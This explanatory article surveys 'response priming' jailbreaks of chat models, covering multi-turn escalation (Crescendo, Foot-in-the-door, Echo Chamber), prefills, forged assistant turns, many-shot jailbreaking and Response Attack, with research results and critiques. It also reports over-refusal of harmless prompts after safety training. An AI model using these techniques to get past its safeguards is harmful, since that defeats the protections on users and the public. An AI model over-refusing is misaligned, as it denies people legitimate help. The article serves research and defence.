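# Response priming in attacks on chat models

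## What is response priming?

Response priming is a way of getting a chat model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to write something it would normally decline. The attacker first gets text into the conversation that makes the forbidden answer look like a natural continuation. This text is often the model's own earlier answers, but it can also be answers that somebody else wrote and labelled as the model's, or an opening or format that the user asks the model to adopt. The final request can then be short and bland, because the surrounding text already makes clear most of what the attacker is asking for.

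Understanding why this can work requires knowing how a chat model processes a conversation and how it learned to refuse.

### How a chat model reads a conversation

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and the model computes again. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, all such models "continue a sequence of tokens", with or without chat training.

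Formatting turns this into a conversation. Software joins the messages into one long string and inserts special markers that show each speaker's role. The usual roles are user, assistant (the model) and system, which holds the developer's standing instructions and normally comes first. At the end, the software adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Each model learns its markers in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones.

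A role label is therefore just more text in the sequence, and models may give it little weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested this by wrapping text written in the style of an assistant in the markers for tool output, which is data that a program has returned to the model. The paper then measured how far a model treated the passage as assistant text. The scores stayed between 85% and 98%, whereas a model that relied on the markers would have scored 0%.

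The model also has no running memory of a chat. By default, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains to developers who connect their software to Claude, the developer sends the full conversation again with every request. In the guide's own example, a two-word greeting takes up 12 input tokens. The next request repeats the greeting and Claude's one-word reply, adds a short question, and takes up 30. (A newer feature, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation so that the developer sends only the new messages.)

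Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for attacks that stretch over several turns, put this into a formula:

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t-1})

Here t numbers the turns, a turn being one user message and the model's answer to it. M is the model, q_t is the user's message at turn t, and r_t is the model's answer. The vertical bar means "given". H_{t-1} is the conversation history before turn t, which consists of every earlier pair of message and answer, from (q_1, r_1) up to (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1}). Once the model has answered, the new pair joins the history:

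H_t = H_{t-1} ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}

At the first turn the history is empty. The notation leaves out the developer's system instructions, which precede everything else, and it writes the history as a set although the order of the messages matters. The answer r_t is an output at turn t and part of the input at every later turn, and the notation captures this loop well. So a user who influences an early answer also influences the input from which the model computes later ones.

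### How models learn to refuse

A model that has only learned to continue text will continue nearly anything, a request for something dangerous included. Developers train it further so that it answers such requests with a refusal. The plainest method is supervised fine-tuning: the developer collects prompts with the answers the model ought to give, and adjusts the model until those answers become probable. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, write the quantity that this training minimises in a form close to the following:

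L(θ) = −E[ Σ_k log π_θ(y_k | x, y_{<k}) ]

The prompt is x, the desired answer is y, and y_k is the answer's k-th token. The term π_θ(y_k | x, y_{<k}) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, assigns to that token given the prompt and the answer's preceding tokens. E is the average over the training examples. Lowering L means making each token of the desired answer more likely. When x is a harmful request, the desired answer is a refusal, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

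Training a model to refuse harmful requests takes few examples. Lu and colleagues trained three models on a mixture of 20,000 ordinary prompts with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, then refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, refused about 75%. The training also led to over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The trained models refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, like "How to kill a python process", where Python is a programming language.

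Lu and colleagues attribute this to similarity between prompts. Training a model to give a certain answer to one prompt also makes that answer more likely for other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters. Refusal therefore spreads from the training examples to prompts that resemble them. By the same reasoning, it should spread less reliably to a harmful request unlike any of the training examples, but their experiments concern harmless prompts and don't test this.

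The same weakness appears in the more elaborate methods that large developers use. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes how the company used to train its models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. When OpenAI's o3 model was given two questions about setting off pyrotechnics that asked for the same technical details, it answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the other, whose wording was slightly more suspicious. With GPT-5, the company moved to a method called safe-completions. During training, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and the reward is their product, so a clearly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. In principle, this suits response priming better than the old method did, because a primed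 request may look innocent while the answer to it does not.

No known training method seems to solve the problem. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared supervised training, training on written-out reasoning about safety, and preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, does not reduce its general ability, and can be corrected with small edits by developers. None of the three methods achieved all of this in the models they tested, which had eight or nine billion parameters, and they advise against treating any of them as a reliable defence.

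A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training is meant to prevent. Innodata, which trains people to test models in this way, describes the result in its *LLM Jailbreaking Taxonomy* (2024) as content that the model would typically decline to provide "if asked directly". Response priming is one family of indirect ways to ask for such content.

### Where the priming text comes from

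Response priming means shaping a model's next answer through earlier answers, real or forged, or by requesting a particular opening or format. Its forms differ mainly in who writes the priming text and what access that person needs.

If the priming uses the model's real answers, the attacker needs only an ordinary chat window. They ask a series of questions, each acceptable on its own, and the model's replies accumulate in the conversation history. Zhang and colleagues stress that the intermediate replies need not be harmful. Early turns may only supply background, or get the model to accept an assumption that a later request relies on.

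Forging answers requires a different kind of access. The developer sends the whole conversation history with each request, and so can write parts of it. Anthropic tells its customers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and developers can have legitimate reasons to write them, such as showing the model the style of answer they want. An attacker with the same access can insert a forged turn, which is a passage labelled as the model's answer that the model never wrote. *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack of this kind.

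A requested framing tries to shape the model's next answer without changing the earlier conversation. The user asks the model to begin with certain words, or to write in a format, role or genre that the forbidden content would fit. The model can ignore such a request, but it can't ignore a prefill, a related technique in which the person sending the request writes the first words of the model's reply and the model has to continue from them. Anthropic accepts prefills only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models.

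The definition of response priming has no sharp boundary. Miao and colleagues classify role-play and hypothetical scenarios as single-turn jailbreaks, separate from attacks on the dialogue history, and that is a reasonable distinction. The argument for a wider definition is that all these forms exploit a model's tendency to produce an answer that fits the surrounding text. None of them needs to insert a competing instruction, whereas prompt injection does so to make a model follow an attacker instead of the developer or user it serves.

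### An unsettled vocabulary

Researchers have not agreed on names. Miao and colleagues call the weakness they exploit "contextual priming", while the software company Promptfoo lists their study in its vulnerability catalogue as *Response-Primed LLM Jailbreak* (2025).

"Priming attack" is the label most likely to mislead, because it has at least two meanings. *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (2023) uses it for supplying the opening of a compliant answer, which most people would now call a prefill attack. *Intrinsic Model Weaknesses* (2025) uses it for a three-stage procedure that exposes the model to harmful context over several rounds. The stages are named "Priming Effect", "Safe Attention Shift" and "Cognitive Dissonance". A success rate for "priming attacks" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the researchers tested.

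The term "prefill attack" is narrower and fairly clear, but Kien Do, a software developer at the security research group TrendAI, calls it "sockpuppeting".

Psychologists used the phrase "response priming" first, for a type of experiment in which a participant presses one key for a diamond and another for a square, as fast as possible. Less than a tenth of a second before each shape appears, the screen flashes another one. The participant responds faster if the flashed shape belongs to the same key, and more slowly and with more mistakes if it belongs to the other key. In these experiments the flashed shape primes the response, whereas in attacks on chat models, earlier responses (or the requested beginnings of new ones) do the priming.

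### How far the comparison with psychology goes

In psychology, priming means that exposure to one thing changes a person's reaction to a later one without the person intending it. Miao and colleagues present their attack as analogous to this. They cite a field study in which French accordion music in a supermarket made shoppers more likely to choose French wine, and a laboratory study in which people shown the Apple logo for milliseconds then produced more creative ideas than people shown IBM's.

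This picture of response priming is helpful because it draws attention to what came before the request and correctly suggests that the earlier material can have an effect without containing any instruction.

The comparison with human priming is weak evidence, and some of the psychology is itself in doubt. Miao and colleagues also cite a 1996 paper by John Bargh and others, known for the finding that people walked more slowly after handling words associated with old age. An attempt to repeat that result failed in 2012, other failures followed, and in 2022 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called behavioural priming research "effectively dead". Priming between related words, such as recognising "nurse" faster after "doctor", has replicated much better. These problems don't count against the attacks on chat models, which researchers test directly on the models, but the wine and logo studies don't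 support the attacks either.

Response priming also differs from priming in people in how the influence works. A subliminal prime in a person typically has no detectable effect after half a second. A chat model processes the conversation again for each reply, so a sentence from the first turn is still in the input at the tenth unless the software has cut it. The prime is not hidden either, since a developer or a monitoring program could read it in full in the input. In people, priming is a by-product of how memory and perception operate, whereas a language model is trained to make the next token fit the tokens before it, so its developers intended it to be sensitive to context. Terms such as "cognitive dissonance", or the "temporary amnesia" that also appears in *Intrinsic Model Weaknesses*, are best taken as metaphors.

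### An example: the film club

Suppose a film club sets up a chat assistant. In the system instructions, the developer tells it to talk about films freely but never to reveal an ending. The club is about to watch *The Salt Ferry*, an invented mystery in which an investigator tries to find out who sank a family's boat. When one member asks directly who sank it, the assistant politely refuses to say. Another member tries to get the answer over four turns.

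At the first turn, the history is empty, and the member asks what the film is about at a deeper level. The assistant replies that the film's theme is loyalty, and how far a family will go to shield one of its own. This answer could appear in any newspaper review, but it implies that the guilty person belongs to the family. The question and answer are now part of the history.

Next the member asks how that theme reaches its climax in the last act. The assistant describes a dinner at which the investigator questions the father, the son and the daughter, and it mentions that the two men turn out to have been ashore on the night of the sinking. It says it will leave the rest for the screening. Together, the two exchanges now in the history leave only one possible culprit, although no sentence names that person.

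In the third turn, the member asks the assistant for a short summary, based on their conversation, for the club's newsletter. The assistant writes a paragraph that runs from the sinking to the dinner table and ends as the investigator turns to the one person who has not yet spoken. Unlike the first two answers, this one is a piece of writing with an obvious gap at the end.

The fourth message asks the assistant to complete its summary, which lacks a last sentence.

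In the notation above, q_4 is this request and H_3 is everything before it. q_4 doesn't mention a film title, a culprit or an ending. It would make no sense in an empty conversation, because there would be no summary to complete. It is a request for a spoiler only because of H_3, most of which the assistant wrote. The request also looks small because little is left to reveal. An attentive member could already guess the answer, and the assistant only has to add one sentence, in a style it has already set, where one would naturally come next in its own paragraph.

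This does not guarantee that the assistant will comply. The input still begins with the instruction never to reveal an ending, and it also contains the assistant's own remark about leaving the rest for the screening, which makes another refusal more likely. A conversation history can prime a model to refuse as well as to comply, and the outcome depends on the model and the details of the conversation. The example is also milder than a real jailbreak, because the rule comes from the film club's developer and not from safety training.

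The other sources of priming text would produce the same sentence in fewer turns. Someone who controls the conversation history could skip the first three turns, write the unfinished summary, label it as the assistant's and send only the last request. Someone who can only use the chat window could ask, in a single message, for a newsletter item that opens by naming the culprit.

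## How do a model's own earlier answers change its later ones?

In the film club example, the assistant itself wrote every answer in the history, and the member only chose the questions. Attacks of this kind proceed in much the same way on any subject.

The attacker opens with a broad, harmless question related to the forbidden content. The model gives a fairly long answer that includes names, details and distinctions the attacker never mentioned. The attacker then picks one of these ("that scene", "the second point") and asks for more, and the new answer is narrower and closer to the goal. After a few rounds, the conversation history contains most of what the attacker wants. The final request asks for a small change to the existing text, such as a different format or a missing last line.

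As in the film club example, the user's messages contain less and less detail, because they use words like "it" and "that" to refer to content the model supplied. A filter that reads only the latest message therefore finds little to flag.

### The effect in ordinary conversations

Models rely on their earlier answers even when nobody is attacking them. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had four models re-answer later messages from real chat logs, with either the full history or a shortened one. In one chat, a user asked for code based on UMAP, a method for analysing complex data, and later asked to replace it with another method, t-SNE. When the history included its earlier code, the model carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug. It wrote the new version correctly when the earlier code was left out.

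Huang and colleagues call this "context pollution". They also found that replacing a model's earlier answers with one-sentence summaries usually worked as well or better, and that 36.4% of users' messages made sense on their own. A priming attack, however, depends on a message that makes no sense without the earlier conversation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured the influence of earlier answers more directly. They gave five models 627 harmless tasks, such as writing code or solving a maths problem, and revealed the details of each task over several turns. After each conversation, they kept the user messages, replaced every earlier answer with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

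The average change was small, but there were large changes in both directions. On tasks with a clear pass or fail, 303 of 595 failures turned into successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes turned into failures. Models did worse at programming without their earlier answers, perhaps because they needed the code they had already written. Some results would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. To check this, the researchers compared the edited histories with a plain rerun for 40 conversations with one model. The edited histories still scored 0.36 higher on average, although these conversations had gone badly to begin with.

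They also replaced one answer at a time. In a typical conversation from a set of 237 that had gone badly, 58% of the replacements made no difference to the final score, 32% improved it and 11% lowered it. None of this involves refusals, but it shows that changing an earlier answer can change a later one while the user's messages stay the same, which the attack requires.

### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) presented Crescendo, an attack developed at Microsoft that uses this influence systematically. It relied unusually heavily on the target model's own words, though earlier jailbreaks had also used several turns. Many jailbreaks of the time put something conspicuous into the user's message, such as instructions to play an unrestricted character, a computer-optimised string of text, or more than a hundred examples of harmful answers.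 Developers can filter out such text once they know about it. Crescendo's messages are ordinary questions and requests, and nearly all the problematic content comes from the model.

Russinovich and colleagues say their attack exploits the model's tendency to follow patterns and to attend to recent text, "especially text generated by the LLM itself". The conversation starts with an abstract question and moves towards the goal in small steps, each building on the last reply. They also built a program that automates the attack, using a second language model to read each reply and write the next message. In their tests, the attack typically needed fewer than five turns.

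In interpreting all the results, it matters that the attacker withdraws any question the target refuses and tries a different one, so neither the question nor the refusal stays in the history. Many chat services allow this through an edit button. The history that the model reads therefore contains only exchanges in which it cooperated. Withdrawing questions tends to remove text like the film club assistant's remark about leaving the rest for the screening, which made a refusal more likely. Without any withdrawals, one of the test tasks still succeeded every time on GPT-4, while others became much harder.

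### What the authors of Crescendo tested

Russinovich and colleagues ran several small experiments to find out why the attack works. They used LLaMA-2 70b, an open model from Meta, because researchers can see its output probabilities, and they chose swearing as a mild test topic.

The simplest experiment started with a friendly remark from one man to another and measured the probability that the next line would be an insult. Adding angrier sentences to the story raised that probability. We would expect this of any system that predicts text from context, and since the experiment involves no request or refusal, it is weak evidence about jailbreaks.

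The next, more informative experiment used a short conversation that was known to work. The first message asked for a brief history of swearing in English, the second for a brief history of one particular word, and the third for a paragraph using "it". The researchers then removed or reworded messages. LLaMA-2 nearly always began a refusal with "I" (as in "I cannot") and often began a compliant answer with "Sure", so they used the probabilities of these two opening words to measure refusal and compliance.

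| Conversation | Compliance with the last message |
|---|---|
| History of the word, with nothing before it | 36.2% |
| History of swearing, then history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, then a paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| All three messages in order | 99.9% |
| All three, but the last one names the word | below 1% |

The harmless opening about swearing in general raises compliance with the second message from about a third to nearly 100%. It also greatly affects compliance with the third message, even though the model's explanation of the word itself comes between them. This is evidence against the idea that only the most recent answer matters. The opening may also work indirectly, by changing how the model writes the answer that follows.

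In the last row, compliance fell from nearly 100% to less than 1% when the final message named the forbidden word, even though the history and the task were the same. This complicates the paper's main hypothesis, that the model generates related content until there is enough to override its safety training. If the history had overridden the training, naming the word should have made little difference. In the film club example, the assistant would complete its own summary but still refuse when a member asks who sank the boat. The history seems to work together with a final message that doesn't name the forbidden thing. This would fit the account by Lu and colleagues, in which refusal spreads to prompts that resemble the training examples. A message that names the word probably resembles those examples more than one that says "it".

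The researchers then gave the model only the first sentence of the answer it had written before the final request, then the first two, and so on, and measured the opening words of its reply each time. Compliance generally rose as they added sentences, except at those where the model had mentioned that the word was controversial. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but when they removed it, the probability of compliance still reached 100%. Removing other influential sentences had similar results. So the effect doesn't depend on a single sentence, and the model's own cautions can work against it.

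*Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), a later article for a general technical audience, describes the attack as building a context in which the forbidden output will "feel like a natural continuation". The experiments support this description for one task on one model, which is now several generations old. The figures in the table are probabilities of an opening word for particular texts, so 99.9% does not mean that 999 out of 1,000 different requests succeeded. A reply that starts with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal or a watered-down answer. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that a model's internal activations for a harmful answer look more like those for harmless text when more of the Crescendo conversation precedes the answer.

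### Foot-in-the-door and Echo Chamber

Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In the classic 1966 experiment, people who had displayed a small safe-driving sign were later more willing to put up a large, ugly one. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) bases an attack on this effect. The attack prepares a series of requests, usually twelve, each slightly more harmful than the one before. If the model refuses a request, the attack either inserts an easier one before it or gets the model to revise its previous answer to match the earlier request more closely.

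Weng and colleagues call the result "self-corruption" and say that the model's alignment weakens over the conversation. One of their measurements gives little support for this. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of the answers rose from 2.32 at the first step to 4.23 at the twelfth, but the requests also became more harmful at every step, so the scores could have risen without any weakening. In a more useful experiment, they kept either the last few steps or the first few followed by a jump to the final request, and the late steps worked better. They conclude that smooth escalation is important and that later turns contribute more than early ones. However, the late steps are also closest in content to the goal, so the result might have little to do with their position. In the harmless conversations that Li, Li and colleagues edited, an answer's distance from the final message had almost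 no relation to its influence. Weng and colleagues call their analysis of the phenomenon preliminary.

Echo Chamber, an attack from a team mostly at the security company NeuralTrust, uses the model's answers more selectively. In *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*, Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) begin with suggestive but innocuous text, choose the part of the reply closest to their goal, and ask the model to expand on it. They repeat this until the model's elaborations amount to the forbidden content. They attribute the effect to a "consistency bias", the model's tendency to continue in line with what it has already written. The Crescendo experiments make this explanation plausible, but the team's own automated test covers only twelve tasks and doesn't isolate the bias, since it compares success rates between attacks.

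The psychological labels need the same caution as "priming". One explanation for the foot-in-the-door effect is that people see themselves differently after agreeing to something. A chat model's earlier answers affect its later ones only through their text in the conversation history, so if an attacker deletes a refusal from that history, the refusal can't affect later replies.

### Order or length?

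Attacks over several turns often succeed where a single message fails. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, compared them with single-message attacks that had the same harmful goals and found that messages that look harmless alone became effective as part of a conversation. But a conversation is longer than a single message, contains more text on the subject, presents its requests in a certain order, and gives the attacker more chances. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an attack that appears better than others may just have been given more attempts.

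The most systematic attempt to separate these explanations is a review from August 2026. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of paper that puts a research field in order), collected 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods and classified them by how the attacker organises the harmful goal. Their taxonomy has four categories, and a method can belong to more than one:

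- Dialogue escalation uses earlier turns to make a later request look coherent and justified.
- Strategy refinement plans the route to the goal explicitly, either in advance or by revising the plan as replies come in.
- Trajectory branching explores several related conversations and uses what it learns in one to steer the others.
- Session splitting divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the answers outside them.

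Foot-in-the-door and Echo Chamber are dialogue escalation attacks, and Crescendo combines escalation with strategy refinement. Session splitting doesn't need priming between the parts, because no single conversation has to contain the whole goal. The taxonomy leaves out single prompts that contain an invented dialogue.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compare two hypotheses. The accumulation hypothesis is that a long conversation history weakens refusal regardless of how the attacker arranges it. The organisation hypothesis is that the arrangement affects refusal even when the amount of text stays the same.

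The first experiment compared three approaches on a public set of 100 harmful requests. The direct approach made the request once. The persistent approach repeated it after each refusal, with small changes of wording, up to ten times. The foot-in-the-door attack escalated over up to ten turns. GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. Against GPT-4o, the three approaches succeeded on 12%, 18% and 71% of the requests. Against Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded on 5%, 9% and 44%. Across these and two other models, persistence raised the success rate by two to six percentage points over the direct approach, and the foot-in-the-door attack raised it by at least 39.

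This is good evidence that repeating a request in the same conversation does not reproduce the effect of escalation. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of order, because the two approaches also fill the history with different content. After five refusals, the history before the sixth attempt contains all five, which makes another refusal the natural continuation. In the escalating conversation, the history contains a series of helpful answers on the subject. The foot-in-the-door attack also removes refused requests from the history and finds easier ones, while the persistent approach does neither. A fairer comparison would give both conversations the same number of cooperative answers, or the same questions in a different order.

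The experiment also doesn't settle whether multi-turn attacks benefit only from extra attempts. Alobaid and colleagues mention earlier work by Yang and others, which argues that some of these attacks may only sample the model's answers repeatedly. The persistent approach gained little from ten attempts, which seems to be evidence against this, but those attempts took place in one conversation, after a growing number of refusals. Ten attempts in ten new conversations might have gained more.

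### Rising, repeated and shuffled questions

The second experiment controls the comparison better. Before each harmful request, it asked a series of preliminary questions from a prepared collection that labels each question by how harmful it is. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues kept the number of turns constant and tried three sequences. In one, the preliminary questions became steadily more harmful; in another, mild questions recurred throughout; and in the third, questions from the different levels came in shuffled order. Each sequence led up to the same 50 harmful requests, and the researchers recorded how many succeeded on seven models.

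| Model | Rising | Mild, repeated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The researchers write that the rising sequence did best on all models, but in their results, repeating mild questions worked just as well on both Vicuna models, and shuffling made no difference on Mistral. On Qwen2, all three sequences succeeded almost every time. With only 50 requests, the difference between rising and shuffled questions on Gemma (36 successes against 33) could easily be chance.

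Only the comparison between rising and shuffled questions isolates the effect of order, because the repeated mild questions also contain less harmful material. In that comparison, order has a large effect on the two Vicuna models and Llama-3, perhaps some effect on ChatGLM, and little or none on the other three models. The rising sequence clearly beats both alternatives only on Llama-3.

The Vicuna results are the strangest. After only mild questions, the model answered nearly every harmful request, which suggests that almost any cooperative history would do, yet a shuffled sequence mostly failed. This may be because shuffling sometimes puts a very harmful question near the start, the model refuses, and that refusal influences its later answers. If so, the order matters because it determines which answers the model gives, and the gradual rise in harmfulness may have no effect of its own.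 Recording how many refusals each sequence produced would help test this.

The experiment also doesn't measure the benefit of building on the model's answers, a central feature of Crescendo. The preliminary questions come from a fixed collection, so they can't refer to particular things the model has said. The results therefore concern the order of the user's questions and whatever answers those questions produce.

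Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude this analysis by saying that their results are consistent with organisation contributing to success beyond the amount of context. The data support this claim, but not the stronger one in the summary at the start of their paper, that success depends more on organisation than on length or the number of queries.

Length alone looks like a poor explanation, and some of the best evidence comes from harmless tasks. Li, Li and colleagues were concerned that replacing earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged" had changed the outcome only by shortening the history. To test this, they took 264 of the conversations and repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original answer. If length had been responsible, the padded histories should have behaved like the originals. Instead, they raised the average score by 0.068, almost exactly as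 much as the short version did (0.069). The content of the earlier answers therefore mattered far more than their length, although the control is imperfect because it matches words instead of tokens and a page of one repeated word is unusual input for a model.

### Does the attacker need the model's particular answers?

Crescendo presents its use of the target's replies as its main advantage, and one of its experiments shows how much this matters. Questions from successful attacks on one model were put unchanged to another. Some no longer made sense because they referred to things that only the first model had said. Most tasks still succeeded at least some of the time, but the success rate for a few fell to almost zero, and attacks that responded to the target's own answers did better.

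*SEMA* (2026) trains a model to write the entire series of messages in advance, without seeing any of the target's answers, and reports higher success rates than the attacks it was compared with. So an attacker doesn't need to tailor each message to the target's answers, at least if the series is well designed. Those answers can still influence the attack, because the target reads them before each new message, and a skilled planner may be able to predict roughly what they will contain.

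*M2S* (2025) complicates the claim that the model's real answers matter to these attacks. It rewrites a multi-turn attack as a single message, so the model receives the whole sequence before answering any of it. Many attacks remain effective in this form, which means part of their power must come from how the user's text presents the goal, not from the model's answers. But the single message may work for a different reason than the conversation does, so its success doesn't show that the conversation would work without the model's replies.

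It is also unclear how much it matters whether the model wrote the earlier answers itself. Weng and colleagues took the full histories of successful attacks on a small Llama model, including its answers, and gave them to other models. GPT-4o-mini produced the harmful answer for 70% of the requests, compared with 95% when the attack built the history with GPT-4o-mini itself. The drop could mean that a model's own words influence it more strongly, or only that the full attack could adapt to GPT-4o-mini's refusals.

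## What if the earlier answers are forged?

Weng and colleagues used forged turns when they gave GPT-4o-mini the history of a successful attack on a Llama model, because GPT-4o-mini had written none of the answers labelled as its own. An attacker can do this deliberately and write the answers to suit the goal. Forging removes the slow part of an attack like Crescendo, where the attacker leads the model through a series of questions and withdraws any it refuses. The attacker can instead write a history in which the model never refused anything.

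### Why forging is possible

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) traces the problem to the usual practice of having the customer's software resend the whole conversation history with each request. This helps a service handle many users efficiently, but the service accepts whatever history it receives without checking it. People who run an open model on their own computer control its entire input anyway.

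Users of an ordinary chat website can type only their own messages. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented exchanges into the history, so the basic form of their attack required a programming interface.

The model has no reliable way to check the history either. It computes its answer r_t from the new message q_t and the history H_{t-1}, which does not record who really wrote each answer. A forged turn sits between the same markers as a real one, so if the words are also the same, the two inputs are identical and the model computes the same probabilities for its next token. It could detect a forgery only from indirect evidence, such as an unusual style or an answer it would have been unlikely to give.

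### From hundreds of forged exchanges to one

Many-shot jailbreaking, the attack that Anil and colleagues studied, relies on quantity. The attacker writes a long series of exchanges in which an assistant helpfully answers harmful questions, and puts the real request at the end. Five of these exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, links this to in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. The effect grew with the number of examples, n, according to a power law:

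−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, E is the average over different requests, and C, α and K are fitted constants. As n grows, the first term on the right shrinks and the harmful answer becomes more likely, and this happens faster when α is larger. Models improved at harmless tasks along similar curves as they received more examples, which supports the link to in-context learning. Ordinary safety training made a harmful answer less likely at the start but did not reduce α, so an attacker could compensate with a longer prompt.

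The Context Compliance Attack, which Russinovich and Salem developed at Microsoft, needs only one forged exchange. In the film club example, the attacker would write an answer in which the assistant discusses the mystery and offers to go through the final scene, then accept the offer. Russinovich and Salem tried 11 tasks on 18 models, with five attempts at each task, and checked the outputs by hand. The attack worked for most tasks on most models, usually at the first attempt. The two Llama 2 models resisted all the tasks, and OpenAI's o1 resisted about half. They do not report how often the models complied with a direct request, and some tasks were fairly mild, such as describing a fight or writing a profanity-filled rant about inflation, so models might have complied with those without the forged exchange.

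In response priming, one forged exchange may be enough because it concerns the same subject as the request. The examples in many-shot jailbreaking show the model that the assistant in this conversation answers harmful questions. A forged answer on the same subject shows this too, and also gives the model something specific to continue.

In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of forged history on ten models. In one, the assistant has begun to comply and the user asks it to go on. The other gives the model a preliminary task, so that the forbidden content comes later in its reply. Meng and colleagues had found that a compliant opening becomes more probable when harmless text precedes it, even if the two don't fit together. Within ten attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 82% with GPT-4o. Both kinds of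 history also use other tricks, including replacing the developer's system instructions, so these figures don't measure the effect of forged answers alone.

Meng and colleagues also found that a forgery that works on one model can fail on its successor. With a single attempt, the forgery in which the assistant has begun to comply succeeded on 57% or 62% of requests with Llama-3-8B, depending on the judge, but on less than 2% with Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that Llama's developers may have fixed this weakness. The same forgery still succeeded on more than 90% of requests with Gemma-2-9B.

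### How Response Attack works

Miao and colleagues ran the most informative experiments on forged answers, removing or changing parts of their attack to see which ones mattered. Their study first appeared in 2025, and they revised it in November 2026.

Response Attack gives the target model a user message that asks for the forbidden content in harmless-sounding terms, a forged answer that a model with weaker safeguards wrote in advance, and a follow-up message that builds on this answer. The target writes only the reply to the follow-up.

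The attack has two versions. In one, the forged answer is complete and already contains harmful information, so the attacker follows up by asking for more. In the other, the forged answer is only an outline, and the attacker asks the target to fill it in. For the film club, a complete forged answer might be a review that names the culprit, followed by a question about the motive. An outline might list the scenes of the last act without describing what happens in them.

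Miao and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sizes of Llama 3, QwQ-32B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing models. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues used a less strict threshold of 4 in their comparison of multi-turn attacks.

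In the main test, the attacker could try up to three different dialogues for each request. At least one succeeded for 94.8% of requests with complete forged answers and for 89.1% with outlines. The experiments on the parts of the attack allowed only one dialogue per request, so their success rates are lower:

| What the model received | Average success |
|---|---|
| Reworded request, complete forged answer, follow-up | 78.7% |
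| Reworded request, forged outline, follow-up | 73.3% |
| Reworded request alone | 48.5% |
| Original request, complete forged answer, follow-up | 57.2% |
| Original request, forged outline, follow-up | 29.9% |
| Reworded request, forged agreement, follow-up | 40.5% |
| Complete forged answer and follow-up, no first request | 75.6% |
| Full dialogue in one message, with role names | 74.6% |
| Full dialogue in one message, without role names | 74.8% |

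(The paper also gives the first figure as 78.8%, but the results for the eight models average 78.7%.)

### What the forged answer contributes

The attack succeeded 78.7% of the time with a complete forged answer and a follow-up message from the user, and 48.5% of the time when Miao and colleagues removed both. The model was therefore responding to a different user message in each condition, and the follow-up may account for part of the 30-point difference. It might be an easier request to accept or work as a second attempt. A cleaner test would keep both user messages and replace the forged answer with harmless text of the same length.

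Once the attacker had reworded the requests, 48.5% of them succeeded without any forged history. Any success rate for the complete attack includes these easier cases.

The experiment with forged agreement is better evidence that the content matters. The researchers replaced the forged answer with a single sentence in which the assistant agrees to help and announces the answer. The success rate fell to 40.5%. If a forged turn showing agreement were enough, this should have worked about as well as the complete answer, but it did worse on average than the reworded request alone.

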